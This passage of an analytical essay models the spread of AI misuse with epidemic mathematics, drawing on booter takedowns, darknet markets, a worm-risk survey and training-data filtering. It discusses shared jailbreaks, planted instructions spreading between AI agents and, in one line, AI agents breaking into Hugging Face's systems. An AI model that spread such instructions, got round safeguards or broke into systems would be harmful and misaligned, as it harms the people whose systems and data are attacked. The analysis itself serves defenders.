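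The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks, even though the services that returned had 80–90% less traffic than before. The second wave had no clear effect. Instead of giving up, customers may have moved to booters that the police had not seized, to new ones or to other methods of attack. At least a quarter of the internet addresses that visited seized sites visited more than one, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

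These data do not give a value for d. Vu and colleagues could not follow individual customers, and new customers may have replaced some who stopped. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so the December seizures may have caused only part of the temporary drop.

Some operators had prepared to move before the police acted. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that, after an earlier round of seizures in 2018, one booter was drawing substantial traffic at a new address within three days. The operator had registered the address six months earlier, and customers' old passwords still worked.

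Researchers can follow users more closely on darknet markets, which sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods, because buyers usually pay in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, studied 24 closures, including police raids, voluntary closures and cases where operators stole customers' money. Five days after a typical closure, the number of users trading on another market was 85% of the number they would have expected to return to the old one. Total trade recovered in nine days on average.

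The users who switched markets were also more active, with the median one having traded about $3,900, ten times as much as the median user who stayed. If committed AI misusers are also the most likely to switch, and they teach more people, a low d could be misleading.

But 85% is not an estimate of d either, because these users moved to other markets that researchers, and potentially police, could still observe. On average, about two thirds of those who moved after a closure chose the same market. Displacement can make users easier to catch if someone monitors the place they move to. Police took advantage of this in 2017, when they closed AlphaBay and many of its users moved to Hansa, which the Dutch police were secretly monitoring.

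Banned AI users also have options that keep them detectable. They can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge killer did, or use another company's hosted model, as some malicious users already do. Only those who move to a private model, or to a host that does not monitor, count towards d. Police could help to estimate d by checking the computers of users whom providers had banned and reported, to see when each user first installed a model.

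### The GovAI survey on computer worms

For some kinds of misuse, a single undetected user could cause enormous damage. One example is releasing a computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied this risk for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that destroyed or locked data in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively.

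Both worms relied on software attacks that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the attacks in April 2017, and others put them in the worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti call such tools elite exploits. They take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything, and are much harder to develop than the rest of a worm. Releasing an open-weight model that could write elite exploits would resemble the 2017 leak, except that the model could also produce new ones.

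In a survey run between July 2025 and January 2026, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) considered a model that would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. If such a model were openly available without safeguards, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the estimate without further progress.

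The survey compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse requests for exploits and protects it against jailbreaks. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get unrestricted access for four months before the developer releases the weights to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk.

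They disagreed considerably about the size of the effect. Some respondents thought it would be small, because skilled attackers could get past the safeguards or steal the weights and sell exploits to others. Some argued that four months was too short to repair so much software, or that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they may not represent the wider field. Halstead and Righetti think the results show only the rough size of the risk. They also find some of the estimates of annual damage implausible, since even without AI progress these were about ten times the historical average.

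In April 2026, after the survey, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Most respondents had not expected the capability described in the survey until around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would have that capability.

### Why private misuse may spread slowly

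Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, believes such a model already exists and that the consequences have been milder than many people feared. He considers GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos in cybersecurity, but saw little public evidence of change a month after its release. He reconsidered after "Black October", a surge in reports of serious software flaws, and still largely holds his view, though nervously.

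Lambert mainly argues that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to bring victims to a malicious website. Each additional step requires skill or effort, and some attackers will give up.

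The same argument applies to the spread of misuse. Unlike the users who made public requests to Grok, someone who runs a model at home has to teach people individually, and each of them needs suitable hardware and has to install the model. If a private misuser shows ten people the method and one in twenty succeeds, each private misuser produces an average of 0.5 new ones, so K_UU is 0.5. Monitoring could then contain the outbreak if displacement is limited.

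But skilled people can remove these obstacles for others. If someone packages the model as a simple program that one person in five can use, the same ten conversations produce two new carriers, and K_UU is 2. Nudify apps have already made one kind of misuse this easy. Booters did the same for attacks on websites, and their customers seem to have had little technical skill. Vu and colleagues report that only about 2% of visits to the seized booter sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address.

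Anyone who packages misuse as a service and wants many customers has to make it easy to find, so police can find it too, and the operator may keep records of who used it. A program that runs entirely on the user's computer avoids these risks once people have downloaded it. K_UU is therefore most likely to be high for misuse that is easy to package and needs only a small model.

### Safeguards that do not depend on detection

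Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested this by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of weapons-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

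The protection failed when the question included the missing information. A user who already has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore still get help. The models tested were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, so the results may not hold for the most capable models. Filtering is probably less suitable for preventing cyberattacks, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find and fix software flaws as to exploit them.

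Repairing software protects against every attacker, including those no one can identify. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software probably install a fix within two weeks to three months. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders who use the closed models could in principle find and repair many flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. However, Lee's experiment suggests that publishing a fix can itself reveal the flaw to attackers.

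Defenders can also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

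Advertising is a cheaper way to reach people whom nobody has identified. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for adverts that warned people searching for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that such attacks are illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues review, the campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

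Even a modest measure can matter near the threshold. In the displacement example, where the sum was 1.05, cutting private users' transmission by about 5% would contain the outbreak. Filtering could help only if the developers of other equally capable open-weight models did the same, since misusers could otherwise choose an unfiltered one. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models so far does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web. A later rule could not remove the copies people already have.

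## Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A virus, a planted instruction and a jailbreak can all pass from one carrier to another. The six cases below differ in who can escape detection and in how much anyone knows about transmission.

| Case | What carriers pass on | Carrier | Undetectable carriers | Evidence of transmission | Measures that act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases with silent infection | a virus | an infected person | people without symptoms, if doctors rely on symptoms | estimates of R and θ for several diseases | vaccines, masks, limits on gatherings |
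| AI agents | a planted instruction | an agent's session or memory | agents whose instruction escapes the classifier | R of 1.3 to 2.1 early in simulated outbreaks | blocking unapproved connections |
| Hosted AI services | a method of misuse | a user | users whose requests no monitor can flag | none, only counts of bans and descriptions of cases | fixes to the model |
| Shared jailbreaks | the text of a prompt | a user who shares it | users who share it only in private | clear copying of text, but no estimate of R | fixes to the model |
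| Sexual deepfakes | the idea and wording of a request | a user whom others can learn from | people who use private apps | similar requests, but no proof of copying | limits on image editing |
| Open-weight models | a method, and sometimes the model itself | a user who runs a model privately | all of them, as far as providers are concerned | none | filtered training data, software repairs |

Only the first two cases have a measured reproduction number. For the four kinds of human misuse, nobody has estimated K_UU, the value that limits what detection can achieve. Even a good estimate would be of little use if the matrix's assumptions do not hold for misuse.

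### The "infodemic" and its critics

In February 2020, the World Health Organization warned that an "infodemic", an overabundance of true and false information, had accompanied the new coronavirus. Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, argue that this metaphor is misleading in three ways. An epidemic has a well-defined cause that scientists can trace to its origin, while many people produce information independently and for different reasons. Unlike catching a virus, reading, believing and sharing information are choices. Some information, such as a news article, reaches its audience by broadcast instead of passing from person to person.

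All three criticisms apply to AI misuse. Many misusers get the idea on their own, they can decide to stop or hide, and thousands of people can learn from one public post.

The metaphor may also encourage bad policy. *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?* (Camargo and Simon, 2021) reports that 18 governments responded to the "infodemic" with decrees and emergency laws between January and July 2020, some of which could restrict the press and free speech. A provider that thought of misusers as infectious might similarly be too quick to ban their friends.

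Simon and Camargo accept that epidemic models can help to explain how information spreads. A branching process requires only that each carrier produces some number of new carriers, and mathematicians first used it to study surnames rather than disease. A larger model can therefore handle most of the differences between misuse and disease, but two are more serious. First, if people copy a behaviour only after seeing several others do it, the threshold at 1 no longer separates growth from decline. Second, if a single act can be catastrophic, staying below the threshold does not ensure safety.

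### Misusers who need no teacher

Diseases can have inflow too. Monkeypox and Nipah virus pass from animals to people, who may infect a few others before the chain ends. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* describes how such diseases keep appearing in people even though R is below 1.

*Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* multiplies the number of people who caught the disease from animals by the average length of a transmission chain, 1/(1 − R), to get the total number of cases.

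This formula can help a provider decide whether to concentrate on inflow or on spread. Halving inflow always halves the total. Halving R reduces it by more than half only if R is above two thirds. At R = 0.9, halving R reduces the total by 82%, but at R = 0.2 by only 11%.

With two types of carrier, the formula becomes

total cases = (I − K)⁻¹ × inflow.

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inflow has one entry for detectable entrants and one for undetectable ones. Each column of (I − K)⁻¹ gives the average number of each type in a chain that starts with one entrant of that column's type. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) shows that the formula is exact for any number of types, as long as the spectral radius of K is below 1.

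Suppose K_DD is 0.2, K_DU and K_UD are both 0.1, and K_UU is 0.8. The spectral radius is then 0.82, so every chain dies out. The determinant of I − K is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, which gives these averages:

| | Chain starts with one detectable entrant | Chain starts with one undetectable entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable carriers | 0.2/0.15 = 1.33 | 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 |
| Undetectable carriers | 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 | 0.8/0.15 = 5.33 |
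| Total | 2 | 6 |
| Total with perfect detection | 1 | 5.5 |

An undetectable entrant therefore leads to three times as many cases as a detectable one. If 50 of each arrive every month, each month's entrants lead to 400 cases, including themselves. Perfect detection would reduce that total to 325. Halving K_UU would reduce it to about 170, even if the provider detected nobody.

These are averages, and individual chains vary widely. *Modeling spillover dynamics* points out that random fluctuations can look like new epidemic waves even when R0 is below 1. If the number of people each carrier teaches varies by chance alone (a Poisson distribution) around an average of 0.9, 41% of chains end with the first carrier, but about one in 60 reaches at least 100 carriers. A provider that discovered one of these large chains might wrongly conclude that misuse had crossed the threshold.

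Inflow is therefore easy to add to the model, but it can make the threshold unimportant. If almost everyone who misuses AI starts independently, every entry in K is close to zero and the total is close to the inflow. The model is still correct, but a provider would gain little by reducing transmission. It would gain more by finding out why people start and stopping them before they do harm.

### Posts that reach thousands of people

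Suppose one carrier in 1,000 teaches 1,500 people through a post, while the other 999 teach nobody. R is 1.5, but only about one carrier in 1,700 starts a lasting outbreak. In the earlier example with the same R, half of all carriers produced three new carriers each, and 38% of carriers started a lasting outbreak.

Such rare events also make R hard to measure. An investigator who traced 500 carriers from the first group would have a 61% chance of finding that none had taught anyone, and might then conclude that R was zero.

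The AI agents in *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed a milder version of this pattern, known as superspreading. The three agents that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run, and the researchers suggest screening widely shared files first. The same approach could work for public posts, since a monitor can read them too. The monitor would have to act quickly, because deleting a post does not affect people who have already read it. Superspreading is a greater threat where the monitor cannot see it. One private channel with thousands of members might be enough to raise K_UU above 1.

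Differences in how many contacts people have can also make outbreaks easier to start. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analysed 814 computer viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000. Those that survived the first two months typically lasted another 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. Yet successful viruses infected only a tiny fraction of computers. Standard models could produce this combination only if every virus happened to be just above the threshold.

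They proposed that the viruses spread on a scale-free network, in which most computers have few connections but some have a very large number. If λ is the rate at which an infected computer infects each contact, divided by the rate at which it recovers, an outbreak can grow when

λ > (average number of contacts) / (average of the squared number of contacts).

Squaring gives well-connected computers a lot of weight. Suppose 99% of computers have 10 contacts and 1% have 1,000. The average is 19.9 and the average square is 10,099, so the threshold for λ is about 1/507. If every computer had 19.9 contacts, the threshold would be about 1/20. In an infinitely large scale-free network, the average square is infinite, so the threshold is zero and even the weakest infection can persist.

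The practical danger is smaller than this suggests. By their approximate formula, if computers have six contacts on average and λ is 0.05, the infection persists in only about one computer in 400. Their later chapter, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, explains that real networks are finite and so do have a threshold, though it may be only a tenth as high as if everyone had the same number of contacts. Protecting the best-connected 16% of computers ended the simulated infection, while protecting computers at random did little to stop it.

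In such a network, the λ needed to reach the outbreak threshold falls to zero, but the threshold is still R = 1. A larger matrix with a separate type for each number of contacts can therefore represent the problem.

The result may also apply less to social media than to email. Well-connected computers matter so much in the model because they are more likely to catch a virus and can infect many others. On social media, someone with a million followers does not usually read a million accounts. If the number of accounts people read were unrelated to the number of people who read theirs, the average number of contacts would determine the threshold, and a few huge audiences would not reduce it to zero.

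### When people respond to monitoring

So far, K has stayed the same however hard the provider looks for misusers. In reality, people who know about the monitoring may hide or give up, so K may change with c.

Suppose detection is perfect. A fraction h of the people who would have become detectable carriers hide successfully, and then behave like any other undetectable carrier. Fear of a ban or prosecution also deters a fraction s of those who would have become undetectable carriers. Each undetectable carrier then produces an average of

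(1 − s) × K_UU + h × K_DU

new undetectable carriers. The second term has the same form as displacement, except that these users hide before anyone bans them.

In the baseline example, K_UU is 1.1 and K_DU is 0.2. If nobody hides, deterring just over 9% of would-be undetectable carriers brings the outbreak below the threshold. If 30% of would-be detectable carriers hide, deterrence has to reach about 15%, or just over 27% if they all hide.

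Monitoring could therefore achieve more than the K_UU limit allows, because it can deter people it could never catch, as long as they don't know they can't be caught. Hiding can also slow the spread. When Discord users asked each other not to post their jailbreaks publicly, they avoided attention but reached fewer people.

We have little evidence on the size of either effect, and nobody has measured h or s for AI misuse. The British adverts about booters seem to have deterred some attackers for a while, but the adverts did not rely on detection. The model can include both effects, but a provider that measured K before introducing a new policy could not assume that K would stay the same afterwards.

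The people around a carrier may also respond. *Epidemic Spread in Human Networks* (Sahneh and Scoglio, 2011) models a disease in which healthy people with infected contacts may become alert and take precautions. The model has two thresholds. The infection dies out quickly below the first and persists above the second. Between them, it spreads at first but dies out as more people become alert.

Suppose people with infected contacts become alert as often as they become infected, and alertness halves their risk. Under the model's equations, the second threshold is then an initial R of 1.5. This is somewhat optimistic, because alert people in the model stay alert permanently.

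The first threshold stays at 1 because so few people are infected near the threshold that hardly anyone has a reason to be careful (Mancastroppa, Karsai and Barrat, 2026, *Adaptive behaviors neutralize bistable explosive transitions in higher-order contagion*).

This kind of caution depends on seeing who is infected. Chai and Karaliopoulos (2026), in *Epidemic spread with asymptomatic infectious period in contact adaptive networks*, simulated networks of 100 people who avoid anyone with symptoms and resume contact after recovery. When more infections showed no symptoms, people kept more of their contacts and more people became infected. The disease also appeared to take hold at a lower transmission rate.

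Lack of symptoms may not be the only reason for that lower threshold, because in the main simulations, infections that begin without symptoms also last 1.9 times as long on average as those that begin with them. By Chai and Karaliopoulos's formula, R0 therefore rises by 91% if every infection begins without symptoms, even when nobody avoids anyone. They also could not settle whether avoidance changes the threshold. It did not in their simulations, but a more detailed approximation in earlier research suggested that it does.

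Friends of a banned AI user may likewise become more careful or lose touch with that person. This would reduce the spread from detectable carriers and so add to c. It would not reduce the spread from undetectable carriers, because their friends never see a ban.

### Immunity and fixes

People who recover from some diseases become immune, but a user who stops misusing AI can start again. In epidemiologists' models of infections without immunity, the infected share of a well-mixed population settles at 1 − 1/R, or a third if R is 1.5. The threshold is the same with or without immunity, because hardly anyone is immune when a new disease starts to spread. The lack of immunity therefore affects how long misuse lasts and how common it becomes, but not whether an outbreak can start.

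Providers can also fix a model against a jailbreak, which protects every user's conversations at once, including those of users no monitor can detect. A vaccination campaign, by contrast, has to reach people one at a time.

The protection may not last, because users can adapt their jailbreaks. Suppose R is 1.5 and each fix leaves only one carrier in ten able to continue with a new version. Over five generations, one carrier becomes 7.6 on average, which the fix reduces to 0.76. Over six, one becomes 11.4, which the fix reduces to 1.14. The provider can therefore contain the jailbreak with a fix every five generations, but not with one every six.

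To fix a jailbreak, a provider has to know the method but not who is using it. One careless user or a report from a researcher may be enough to reveal it. A jailbreak could spread mainly among undetectable users and still be easy to stop if someone eventually revealed it. This makes misuse of hosted models easier to control than the comparison with disease suggests. The advantage disappears once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

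### Behaviour that needs several examples

A person can catch a cold from one infected contact, but Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that people often need to see several others do something costly, risky or controversial before doing it themselves. They call this a complex contagion. Several examples can make a behaviour seem more credible or acceptable, and some activities only become worthwhile when enough people take part.

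The spread of a complex contagion depends on how many different sources a person hears from. If a person needs to hear from two friends, ten conversations with the same friend have no effect. A disease can spread in one meeting, and repeated meetings with the same infected person increase the risk. If each meeting carries a 5% risk, ten meetings carry a risk of about 40%.

Centola and Macy illustrate the consequences with people arranged in a ring, each of whom knows the two nearest people on either side. A disease can reach the other side through a single friendship across the ring, but a behaviour that people adopt only after exposure to two sources needs at least three well-placed friendships. Such behaviour spreads most easily within groups whose members know one another, so a single post from a stranger may do little to spread it.

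A complex contagion has no simple threshold at R = 1. Suppose each person has ten randomly chosen contacts and misuses AI in the next generation only if at least two of them do so now. A single carrier never produces another, so every entry in K is zero and R is zero. The matrix therefore predicts that misuse will always die out. But the outcome depends on how many people misuse AI at the start:

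| Share misusing AI at the start | Next generation | Generation after that |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Misuse disappears below a tipping point of about 2.5% and grows above it. No values of the matrix K can reproduce this, because a matrix adds up the effects of separate carriers, and here carriers have an effect only in combination.

The K_UU limit also fails. Suppose 3% of people misuse AI and a third of them are detectable. If the provider bans that third and any new detectable carriers, the remaining 2% are below the tipping point. Misuse then dies out even if the provider never finds an undetectable carrier, because the undetectable carriers needed some of the examples that detectable ones had been providing.

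Many real behaviours may spread in both ways, with one example sometimes enough but several more persuasive. Mancastroppa and colleagues find that the ordinary threshold still determines whether an outbreak can grow from a few carriers, but that an already large outbreak may continue below it. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks*, a 2026 review, reports that such sudden jumps in outbreak size are common in models of group contagion. A provider that allowed misuse to become widespread might therefore have to reduce R well below 1 to end it.

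Real social life may produce such jumps less often than the models do. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (2026) finds that, with the group sizes and timing measured in real social systems, jumps require extremely strong reinforcement. In simulations by Mancastroppa and colleagues, the jump disappeared and the ordinary threshold returned when people became more careful as more of their groups became infected. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that distant ties speed up the spread after all if people do not follow the rule strictly.

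The objection is probably more serious for some kinds of misuse than for others. Copying a public request to Grok took almost no effort, so seeing one example may have been enough to prompt someone to do it. Joining a fraud scheme is riskier, and people may first want reassurance from several others, which online communities can provide. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), social media can connect distant groups through many ties at once, which allows members to reinforce one another's behaviour.

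### When one act is enough

The reproduction number weights every carrier equally, so someone who makes one offensive image counts as much as someone who releases a computer worm that causes $10 billion of damage. For the most serious kinds of misuse, what matters is whether anyone succeeds, even if that person never teaches anyone else.

Suppose 1,000 people a year start misusing AI independently, and each misuser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The table assumes the number of misusers equals its average.

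| R | Misusers per year | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 18% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

All three values of R are below the threshold. Reducing transmission helps a great deal, but even with no transmission, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10% every year.

A larger model can represent differences in harm by multiplying the number of carriers of each type by the average harm they do. This gives the expected damage, which is what a government would want to know. But the threshold no longer separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. A kind of misuse with an R of 1.2 that causes only minor harm may be a smaller problem than one with an R of 0.1 that could kill thousands of people.

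Detection efficacy, c, is also the wrong measure for such cases, because it measures only how much transmission detection prevents. If a provider bans every misuser right after their first serious act, before the misuser has taught anyone, c is 100% even though all of those acts took place. To prevent a catastrophe, the provider has to recognise the preparations and intervene before the act.
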